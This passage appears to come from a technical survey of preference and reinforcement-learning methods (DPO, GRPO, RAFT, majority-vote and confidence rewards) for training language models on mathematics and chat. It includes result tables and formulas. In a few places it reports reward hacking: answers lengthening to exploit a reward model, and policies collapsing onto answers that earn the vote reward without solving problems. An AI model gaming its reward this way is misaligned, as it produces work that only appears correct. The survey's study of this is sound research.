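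The standard errors come from sampling 50 solutions to each problem, so they don't include differences between training runs. They are about as large as a single pass through each test would produce, and the averages over 50 passes are probably more precise. Even so, ranking online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO would require repeated training runs. GRPO scored only 55.7% on Math500 with groups of four, so its settings made a larger difference than the choice among the three methods.

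### The same test with a reward model's labels

For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the verifier with a public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, and took their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. DPO paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and GRPO used the scores directly. With GPT-4o as the judge, the results on two chat benchmarks were:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
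|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0 (1.6) | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 39.4 (1.7) | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 61.1 (1.6) | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | 58.5 (1.5) | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 62.8 (1.5) | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 59.1 (1.4) | 54.3 |

The brackets again show standard errors, and the 95% intervals for Arena-Hard extend at most 2 to 3 points either side. Offline DPO achieved 27% of GRPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 39% on Arena-Hard. With an older GPT-4 model as the judge, it achieved about half of GRPO's gain on both. Online DPO scored higher than GRPO on one benchmark and lower on the other.

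Fresh answers therefore helped at least as much here as in mathematics, but training was less stable. Refreshing every 100 steps didn't work with these settings, where 32 steps covered all 1,000 prompts. The answers also grew longer during online training because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues selected checkpoints using a length-corrected reward, and both benchmarks are designed to control for length, but some of the gain may still come from exploiting the reward model.

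The source of the labels still mattered. Online DPO on the chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat and maths prompts, with the reward model scoring the chat and the verifier scoring the maths, gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

### Why a fixed set of answers falls short

One likely cause is that the offline answers go out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the starting policy often misreads "2.5 hours" in the train question. Training on the offline pairs teaches it to avoid this mistake, and the DPO weight on those pairs then shrinks towards zero. If the policy then tends to make a division error, the fixed pairs may contain no example of it. An online run would soon include that error among its rejected answers.

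A fixed set of samples also prevents exploration, because an offline run never draws new samples as the policy improves. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, eight samples have only a 15% chance of including a correct solution. Training on other problems might raise the success rate to 20%, and eight new samples would then have an 83% chance of including one.

About half of the NuminaMath problems in each batch yielded no pair because their samples were all right or all wrong. GRPO learns nothing from such problems either, so they alone don't explain why GRPO beats offline DPO. But an offline run loses these problems permanently, while an online run can use a problem once the policy starts to solve it.

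*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) analyses the difference through coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible answers the training data contain. In its theory, offline DPO needs broad coverage to converge, while online methods need only partial coverage.

Likelihood displacement may also have limited the offline run's performance. Lanchantin and colleagues tried adding the likelihood term for the chosen answer, but only in runs with refreshed answers. It did not help there, which they attribute to the chosen answers not becoming much less likely. Training on every pair of correct and incorrect answers to a problem, instead of one random pair, also made no substantial difference.

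### The reference model as a second difference

In the mathematics experiments, the online and semi-online DPO runs replaced the reference model with the latest copy of the policy, while the offline run kept the original. A looser KL penalty may therefore explain part of the gap between the offline run and the other two.

In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy under the penalty raises the share of correct answers from 25% to 71%. If that policy becomes the new reference model, the same formula raises the share to 95%. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proves in general that if each round reaches its optimum, $T$ rounds with a refreshed reference model give the same result as one round with $\beta/T$.

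Their method, GGPO, uses the relation between reward and implicit reward that underlies DPO, but applies it to a group of $m$ answers with verifier rewards $r_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GGPO}} = \beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e^{R_i/\beta}\Big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m R_i, \qquad R_i = r_i - \hat r(y_i)$$

The loss is zero when the verifier's reward minus the implicit reward is the same for every answer in the group. With one correct and one wrong answer and $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is about 0.22 at the start of training. It reaches zero when the correct answer's implicit reward is 1 higher than the wrong one's. In an ablation, GGPO averaged 46.58 on five maths benchmarks with a regularly refreshed reference model and 32.96 with a fixed one.

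A fixed reference model can't fully explain the offline gap, though. In the chat experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the original reference model in all the DPO runs, and offline DPO still fell far behind.

Zhang and Zhang also tested how well different losses tolerate outdated answers. When they increased the number of policy updates between refreshes from 8 to 128, GGPO kept its accuracy and GRPO lost some. GGPO also did better than GRPO on a fixed pool of answers. GRPO usually corrects for outdated answers by weighting them by how much more or less likely the current policy is to write them than the earlier policy was. These weights can become unstable over long answers. If every token is 1% more likely than before, a 500-token answer is about 145 times as likely. Limiting the weights makes training steadier but introduces bias, whereas DPO and GGPO need no such weights.

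Because of this tolerance, a semi-online run can generate the answers for its next hundred steps in parallel, without waiting for the policy to update after each step. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test GRPO with outdated answers, so their results don't show whether GRPO could have used the same schedule.

### Are the starting model's answers uninformative?

Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, argue that offline DPO falls short mainly because the starting model's answers contain too little useful contrast, and that mismatch between the policy and its training data does not fully explain the shortfall. They consider problems that the model solves in about half of its attempts more informative than problems it almost always or almost never solves.

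To test this, they first trained a model with GRPO for $K$ steps. They froze the result and had it write eight answers to each of 1,500 problems from the MATH dataset. A verifier marked the answers, and every problem with both correct and incorrect answers supplied one pair. They then went back to the original model and trained it offline with DPO on these pairs. The loss and the starting model stayed the same, so only the model that wrote the answers varied. MATH-500 accuracy, averaged over five random seeds, and computing time in hours on one A100 processor were:

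| Training | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Qwen hours | Llama-3.1-8B accuracy | Llama hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1 | – | 45.8 | – |
| Offline DPO, K = 0 | 56.2 | 2.2 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
| Offline DPO, K = 150 | 62.4 | 3.8 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
| Offline DPO, K = 300 | 59.2 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 7.8 |
| Offline DPO, K = 500 | 58.5 | 10.4 | 49.4 | 11.4 |
| Offline DPO, K = 700 | 56.4 | 14.5 | 49.2 | 16.8 |
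| Offline DPO, K = 1,000 | 57.6 | 20.8 | 47.9 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, 2 samples per problem | 51.6 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| GRPO, 4 samples per problem | 53.2 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 |

For Qwen, 150 steps of warm-up added 6.2 points, even though the pairs now came from a different policy from the one DPO was training. This suggests that mismatch between the policies wasn't the main problem, since it should have made these pairs work less well than the original model's own. The number of pairs doesn't explain the gain either, as it varied only between 680 and 708.

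The evidence that informativeness explains the gain is much weaker. Verma and Ravindran measured informativeness as the share of usable problems on which three to five of the eight answers were correct. This share was highest at K = 150, and its reported correlation with final accuracy was 0.37. With only six values of K, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 to be distinguishable from chance. K = 700 had the second-highest share but the second-lowest accuracy, and without K = 150 the published figures give a negative correlation.

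Better labels may account for some of the benefit of warm-up, at least for Llama. About 30% of the original Llama model's answers had no final result that the verifier could read, so some correct solutions were labelled as rejected. Warm-up taught the model the required format. The need to learn this format could also explain why Llama needed a longer warm-up than Qwen.

The low GRPO scores don't show that offline DPO is the better procedure. To save time, Verma and Ravindran stopped GRPO's answers at 384 tokens but allowed 512 or 896 tokens for the answers in the DPO pairs. A correct solution that ran past the limit counted as wrong, so GRPO received worse labels from the same verifier, a problem Verma and Ravindran acknowledge. They also used small GRPO groups, of two and four, and Lanchantin and colleagues had found that GRPO scored 2.4 points lower with groups of four than with groups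 of eight.

The choice of problems and the sampling temperature more clearly affected the number of pairs. Replacing the hardest level of problems with an easier one raised the share of problems that yielded a pair from 26% to 47%. Raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 had a similar effect, because the attempts were more varied and more often included a correct one.

### Iterative DPO at lower cost

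Refreshing the answers a few times may be enough. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 MATH problems. In each round, the policy sampled new answers, a verifier marked them correct or incorrect, and DPO trained on pairs with one of each. The team raised the sampling temperature in the later rounds, after progress had almost stopped, to get more varied answers.

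They compared the result with two models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, from the same starting model and the same number of problems:

| Model | Average of five maths benchmarks | Math500 | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 64.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2 | 74.8 | 4 A800s, under 1 day |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 48.8 | 77.2 | 32 H100s, 1.5 days |
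| PURE-VR | 47.7 | 79.8 | 8 A100s, 1 day |

Iterative DPO used fewer than 96 processor-hours, compared with 192 for PURE-VR and 1,152 for SimpleRL-Zero. The processors differ and the H100 is the fastest of them, so these figures understate the compute saved relative to SimpleRL-Zero. But the teams weren't trying to minimise compute or match each other's settings, so not all of the difference comes from DPO.

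The averages are too close to rank the methods. One of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by about 0.7 points. On Math500, which is much larger, both reinforcement-learning models were ahead, by 2.4 and 5.0 points. SimpleRL-Zero's scores also come from its developers' report.

The gain from DPO also depends on the starting model. One round of DPO with verifier labels raised Qwen2.5-7B's average across four maths benchmarks from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to be at a disadvantage in long training runs because it explores too little.

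### What the wrong answers contribute

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with an even simpler procedure called RAFT. The policy writes four answers to each problem, the verifier discards the wrong ones, and the policy learns to imitate the rest. An improved version, RAFT++, adjusts for answers that have become slightly outdated and limits the size of each update. Average accuracy on three maths benchmarks was:

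| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2 | – |
| RAFT | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| RAFT++ | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Reinforce (basic policy gradient) | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| PPO | 51.8 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | 53.9 | 29.4 |

With Qwen, iterative DPO achieved 81% of GRPO's gain, RAFT 87% and RAFT++ 95%. The DPO run used separate code, so different settings may explain part of its shortfall. Xiong and colleagues give no computing times, but GRPO and RAFT both generated about 4,100 answers per round, so filtering did not reduce the amount of generation.

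RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first but slowed after about 100 rounds, by which time its answers had become much less varied. GRPO kept more variety and eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that learning from wrong answers helps mainly by preserving exploration.

Wrong answers were less useful when a problem had no correct ones. Reinforce, which pushes down every wrong answer without comparing it with others, improved most when the researchers removed problems that the policy had failed on every attempt. GRPO and DPO already skip these problems, so they don't have this weakness. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added little.

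### When GRPO itself learns little

Matching GRPO is weak evidence that a method works well on tasks where GRPO barely improves the policy. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to diagnose faults in synthetic records of failed AI training jobs. A program graded the diagnoses and gave partial credit. In a pilot, 15 steps of GRPO raised the average score on the hard test set from 0.311 to 0.314. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised it to 0.785.

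Extending GRPO to 60 steps gave 0.325, while a second pass over the demonstrations gave 0.828. Sixty steps, or 7,680 sampled answers, is still a short run, and the larger Olmo 3 model was still improving after 2,300 steps. The experiment also covers only one small model, one training seed and one artificial task.

The demonstrations also provided more information than the verifier, because they included the right diagnosis, while a verifier can only score what the policy writes. If the policy seldom writes a good diagnosis, GRPO has little to reinforce. The program that generated the tasks also produced the demonstrations, so they were always correct, which is true of few real datasets.

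GRPO also added almost nothing after the demonstrations. It scored 0.830 on the hard set, and the score on a set with unfamiliar variations rose from 0.855 to 0.858. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the remaining mistakes were too consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that the fine-tuned model hadn't fully solved, three sampled answers all received the same score, which leaves no difference for GRPO or DPO to learn from.

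## Comparison with verifier-based training when the labels are weaker

Researchers can measure how much weaker labels hurt online training by replacing the verifier and keeping everything else fixed. Most published experiments of this kind use GRPO or a similar reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their results apply only indirectly to preference losses, because DPO weights wrong labels differently.

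### Majority votes as rewards

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the answer key with the policy's own majority answer. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy samples $N$ solutions to a problem and a script extracts their final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$. The reward of solution $i$ is

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \hat a = \text{the most frequent of } a_1,\dots,a_N$$

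The rest of the method is ordinary GRPO. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem for the vote and trained on 32 of them. They trained the policy on the benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then evaluated it on the same benchmark.

Training with votes as rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500 and from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers as rewards, and training with votes came close to the same score. Both runs trained on the test questions, so the result shows only that votes can replace the answers to a known set of problems.

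TTRL also helped on AIME 2024, where the most common answer was usually wrong. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", which are correct rewards computed from a wrong label. Suppose eight attempts at the train question give 86.4 km/h twice, the correct 72 once, and five other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 86.4, but the five other wrong answers correctly get zero, so five of the eight rewards are right. On AIME 2024, the voted answer was initially correct on 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right.

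The 92% overstates the quality of the votes. Only about 13% of the starting model's attempts were correct, so giving every answer a reward of zero would have been right about 87% of the time. In the example, GRPO raises the probability of the two solutions ending in 86.4 and lowers that of the correct one, even though most of the rewards are right.

### Confidence as a reward

Confidence rewards don't require a final answer that a script can count. They depend only on how sure the policy is of each token it writes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give the formulas for self-certainty and for the entropy reward:

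$$r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big), \qquad r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The entropy $H$ is zero if the policy is certain of the next token and highest if all tokens are equally likely.

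Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, and the policy gives one a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Self-certainty is then 0.43 and entropy is 0.94. If the probabilities change to 0.97 and 0.01, self-certainty rises to 2.08 and entropy falls to 0.17, so both rewards (self-certainty and negative entropy) increase. Neither reward depends on whether the answer is correct, so a policy that confidently misreads "2.5 hours" still earns a high reward.

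These rewards can also fail in ways that voting doesn't. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five different rewards. Accuracy declined most slowly with majority votes and self-certainty. The entropy reward led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

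### Reported gains beside gold labels

Wilson and colleagues collected results from papers that report scores for the starting model, a run with gold labels and a run without them. The table below uses their figures for methods that did not train on the test questions. INTUITOR rewards self-certainty, and SRT rewards agreement with the majority answer. RESTRAIN spreads its labels over several answers instead of using only the majority answer and, according to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), penalises low-confidence answers. Scores are percentages.

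| Reward | Policy | Test | Start | Gold labels | Weak labels | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 60.9 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 98% |
| Majority vote | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 59.1 | 69% |
| SRT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 52.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 92% |
| SRT | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 43 | 78 | 78.5 | 101% |
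| SRT | Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | 52 | 86.5 | 71 | 55% |
| SRT | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 46.4 | 76% |
| INTUITOR | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 4.6 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 95% |
| INTUITOR | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 60.9 | 73.1 | 70.2 | 76% |
| INTUITOR | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 59.5 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 111% |
| INTUITOR | Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 107% |
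| INTUITOR | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 | 90% |
| INTUITOR | OLMo-2-7B-SFT | GSM8K, MATH-500 | 49.7 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 98% |
| RESTRAIN | Qwen3-4B-Base | Six benchmarks | 38.0 | 51.4 | 51.0 | 97% |
| RESTRAIN | OctoThinker-8B | Six benchmarks | 19.2 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 81% |

The median share is about 93%, similar to what ScPO recovered offline. Several shares are imprecise, though, because gold labels added only 4 to 6 points to the Llama, OLMo and DeepSeek models. Wilson and colleagues read the SRT scores off a graph of the final training step. RESTRAIN's 97% falls to about 80% on the four mathematics benchmarks alone.

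TTRL would score about 110% on this measure, but the comparison is unfair because its policies trained on the test questions, while the gold-label models (Oat-Zero) trained on separate problems.

The share of the gold-reward gain that training on votes achieves also depends on how the test counts success. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems in the same order, once with gold rewards and once with votes. After 20 steps, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 26.2 points with gold rewards and 23.7 with votes, so votes achieved 90% of the gain. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with gold rewards but only to 77.2% with votes, about 26% of the gain. With votes, the model mainly learned to give in one attempt the answer it would already have reached by majority vote.

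### Majority votes with online DPO

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, provide a more direct link to preference losses. They trained with online DPO on pairs from the policy's latest samples, treating solutions that reached the selected answer as chosen and the others as rejected. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, modifies this procedure in three ways:

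- For each problem, it gives more weight to pairs that the policy's implicit reward already orders as labelled. The narrower the majority, the stronger this weighting.
- Instead of counting votes, it selects the answer whose solutions gained the most total log-probability in the previous update.
- It stores the solutions to a problem once they all agree, and trains on them again if a later selection contradicts them.

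PC-Dr.DPO was compared with TTRL and with RENT, which uses an entropy reward, on five models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six benchmarks. As in TTRL, the policies were trained on the test questions. PC-Dr.DPO ended above the model's starting score in 27 of the 30 model-benchmark combinations and TTRL in 23, while RENT did so in 7 and collapsed in 11.

PC-Dr.DPO also changed the weighting, the selection of answers and the handling of settled problems, so this doesn't show that DPO tolerates wrong votes better than GRPO does. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version with ordinary vote counting scored 44.6% on AMC, a set of competition problems, and 71.4% on MATH-500, compared with 44.8% and 70.9% for TTRL. With the same votes, the two procedures performed about equally on these tests. Wang and colleagues report no run with gold labels, so the share of the gold-label gain that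 online DPO recovers is unknown.

### Why some gaps look too small

A low starting score makes training on weak labels look more effective than it is. Before further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores about 43% on MATH-500 in the SRT comparison, 46.7% in Zuo and colleagues' paper and 64.8% in the iterative DPO study by Tu and colleagues. The model is the same, so the differences must come from the prompt, the sampling, the length limit or the script used to extract answers.

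TTRL's results by difficulty suggest that one cause is that weak labels can teach a model to finish its answers almost as well as gold labels can, as may have happened with ScPO. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072 tokens, and many had probably run into the limit or lacked a readable result. After TTRL, answers to these problems averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

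This kind of improvement adds roughly the same amount to both gains, which pushes the share recovered towards 100%. In the table, Qwen2.5-1.5B starts at 4.6%, and INTUITOR recovers 95% of the gain. If a better prompt had raised the starting score to 50% without changing the final scores, INTUITOR would have recovered 12.1 of 15.4 points, or 79%.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that some Qwen models also improve with rewards that contain no information about correctness, including random ones. For example, if gold labels added 20 points, votes 18 and random rewards 10, votes would recover 90% of the total gain but only 80% of the gain beyond what random rewards produce. Most comparisons don't include a random-reward run, so the percentages they report may overstate how much the labels contributed.

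Later papers looked for the cause of these gains. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to contamination: the models may have seen the test problems during pretraining. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2025) examines the roles of entropy and of clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy. Wilson and colleagues list both spurious rewards and contamination as possible sources of gains from label-free training, and they warn that they trained only a Qwen model.

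Reporting only a run's best checkpoint can also hide a gap. Someone with gold labels can keep the best checkpoint from a run that improves and then collapses, but without those labels they may not know when to stop. Wang and colleagues therefore reported the final checkpoint of every run. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, a failure that the best checkpoint might not have shown.

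### Sharpening and the later decline

He and colleagues explain both the early gains and the collapse by sharpening, which makes the policy more certain of what it already prefers. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If the majority reward stays fixed and training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty, this probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

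Suppose the policy misreads "2.5 hours" and answers 86.4 km/h in five out of eight attempts, so $p$ is 0.625. With $\beta = 0.5$, one such round raises $p$ to 0.92 and a second raises it to 0.99. He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes it more likely. In the limit, the policy gives only that answer. A single gradient step moves only part of the way to $p'$, so convergence is slower in practice.

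Under these assumptions, training can't correct a wrong majority, but TTRL did better than the theorem allows. According to Wilson and colleagues, the majority answer among 64 samples from untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was correct on 66.4% of MATH-500. Sharpening alone would have raised single-attempt accuracy only to that level, but it reached 83.4%. Some majorities must have changed from wrong to right, probably because training on one problem affects the answers to others.

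He et al. found signs of both processes. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. The model's most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them. In another test, they trained separately on six problems for which the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong, and the answers to two unseen problems still changed from wrong to right.

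On a larger scale, the gains didn't last. He et al. trained the same model on DAPO-17k, which has about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on votes at first matched or exceeded training on gold labels on three competition benchmarks, but then accuracy fell while the vote reward kept rising. Changing the temperature, batch size, KL penalty or number of samples altered when the decline began, but almost no setting prevented it. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data.

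### Why more problems can make training less stable

He et al. trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the policy learned to earn the vote reward without solving the problems. The results for 32 and 512 problems each held across all three random seeds.

Training on small sets was safe even with bad labels. He et al. trained on 32 problems selected because the majority answer was almost always wrong, and accuracy on two other benchmarks still improved. They suggest that training on a few problems changes the policy only locally, while training on many changes its general behaviour.

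Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a more specific explanation based on a simplified model. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one answer over the other on problem $i$ are

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The term $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, while all problems share $v$. The shared part could be a preference for a format or for a particular number, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly it affects each answer. On average, training on majority votes changes the log-odds at the rate

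$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $F$ is the push towards the current majority answer and $\overline F$ is its average over all problems. The first term shrinks as $N$ grows, because each problem appears in fewer batches. The second term doesn't shrink, because every problem contributes to the shared part.

The two terms compete. Voting raises the probability of each problem's own majority answer, with a push that weakens as that probability rises. But with three samples per vote, a small preference shared across problems reinforces itself while both answers have probabilities between 21% and 79%. A larger training set keeps problems in this range for longer. If the shared preference grows enough to override the preferences on individual problems, the policy gives the same answer to every problem and still earns the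 full vote reward.

Ding derives an approximate critical number of problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big[F^*/F(a)\big]}$$

The constant $\delta$ is the size of the random fluctuation that starts the shared preference. $F(a)$ is the push at the initial log-odds $a$, and $F^*$ is the largest push, reached at the edge of the undecided range. If the policy initially gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the critical number is about 900. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers it to about 220. In this simplified model, a policy that starts above 79% on every problem doesn't collapse, however many problems there are.

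This account fits He and colleagues' experiment. Every run had the same number of steps, so the policy saw each problem 600 times in the set of 32 but only about 38 times in the set of 512. With the smaller set, the policy had far more time to settle each answer before a shared preference could take over.

In Ding's experiments with a small Transformer, removing the shared part prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again. Predictions from the initial network ranked the runs by risk of collapse, but they were no more accurate than predicting that every run would collapse. The theory is therefore better at explaining why size matters than at predicting a safe size for a particular model.

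Training on a small set can also fail. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but TTRL and PC-Dr.DPO both collapsed on it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which initially solved fewer than 1% of them. Zuo and colleagues, however, trained on all 500 MATH-500 problems and reported large gains. The boundary between 128 and 512 problems comes from one model and one dataset, so it shouldn't serve as a general rule.

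### The collapse step as a predictor

He and colleagues also use the timing of collapse to predict how much a model will gain from training on gold labels. They train the model on majority votes and record the "model collapse step", at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards match the gold rewards. By then, almost every sample agrees with the majority and is wrong.

Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more on AIME 2024 from gold-label training. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this gain better than the difference between its success rates with one attempt and with 256. Finding that step for all seven models took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for the gold-label runs.

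The test used only seven models, and their collapse steps fall into two groups. In the version that needed the least compute, three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195. A strong correlation could mostly reflect the difference between these groups. He et al. also say that the method needs no gold labels, but their definition of collapse compares each vote reward with a gold one. Without an answer key, users would have to detect collapse some other way.

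### Checking the voted answer

A confident but wrong majority can't be detected from the policy's own votes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round, and proposes checking the answer with an external tool.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A vote among the policy's solutions selects an answer, and software translates the problem and that answer into a formal statement and looks for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with that answer earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Only one answer per problem needs checking, which limits the computation required.

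If there is no accepted proof, a fallback called ResZero penalises the majority answer and ranks the others by their popularity among the remaining samples. Let $\alpha$ be the share of samples that gave the majority answer. The fallback reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases}-c\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the majority answer}\\ \alpha\,(s_i - \bar s) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

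Here $s_i$ is the share of the other minority samples that agree with sample $i$, $\bar s$ is the average of these shares, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The rewards add up to zero.

Suppose eight attempts at the train question give 86.4 five times, 72 twice and 75 once, and Lean can't confirm 86.4. With $c = 1$, each attempt ending in 86.4 gets about −0.23, each one ending in 72 gets 0.49 and the one ending in 75 gets 0.18. TTRL would have rewarded 86.4 and reinforced the mistake.

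Chen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. They report that it did better on mathematics than other label-free rewards, including majority votes and self-certainty, and that its single-attempt accuracy was comparable to that of training on gold labels. With several attempts per problem, it did better than gold-label training, which they attribute to more varied answers.

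A missing proof doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. If the majority answer of 72 is correct but the software mistranslates the question, ResZero penalises the correct solutions. Such failures could recur on every problem of a certain type, which would make the errors systematic. JURY-RL is also limited to problems that software can state formally.

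## Conditions under which weak signals are adequate

Weak labels recover nearly all of the gain from gold labels in some experiments and ruin the policy in others. The outcome depends on the error rate and on whether the errors are systematic, whether the model already has the skill in question, and whether some ground truth is available to correct for what the weak labels miss.

### Label errors must not share a direction

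Wilson and colleagues compare the total update from a batch of prompts under weak labels with the total under gold labels, using the same sampled answers:

$$G_{\text{weak}} = (1-s)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E, \qquad E \perp G_{\text{gold}}$$

The number $s$ is the shrinkage, the share of the gold update that is missing from the weak update. The vector $E$ is the misdirection, the part of the weak update perpendicular to the gold one. Shrinkage acts like a lower learning rate and mostly slows training, while misdirection changes what the policy learns.

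On average, random errors only shrink the update. If a checker flips each reward independently with probability $e$, the average reward is $1-e$ for a correct answer and $e$ for a wrong one, so Gupta and Joshi's shrinkage factor $J$ equals $1-2e$. With two correct answers out of eight and no errors, subtracting the group mean gives 0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. At $e = 0.3$, the averages become 0.3 and −0.1. Both are 0.4 times their original values, so the expected update is 0.4 times as long and points the same way. The proof leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but restoring it changed the measured direction of majority-vote updates very little.

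Errors on different prompts can also have something in common. Let $\rho_g$ be the average alignment between the gold gradients of two prompts, and $\rho_e$ the same for the errors. If a fraction $q$ of $B$ prompts has wrong labels, and errors and gold gradients are about equally large, the relative size of the misdirection, $R = \|E\|/\|G_{\text{gold}}\|$, follows

$$R^2 = q\,\frac{1+(qB-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

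If $\rho_e$ is zero, the total error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$, while the gold signal eventually grows in proportion to $B$. With $q = 0.3$ and $\rho_g = 0.02$, misdirection then falls from 0.36 at 64 prompts to 0.22 at 256 and 0.12 at 1,024. If the errors are as coherent as the gold gradients, misdirection at the same batch sizes is 0.43, 0.35 and 0.32. As $B$ grows, it approaches a floor of $q\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.3 here.

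### Gradient measurements on five models

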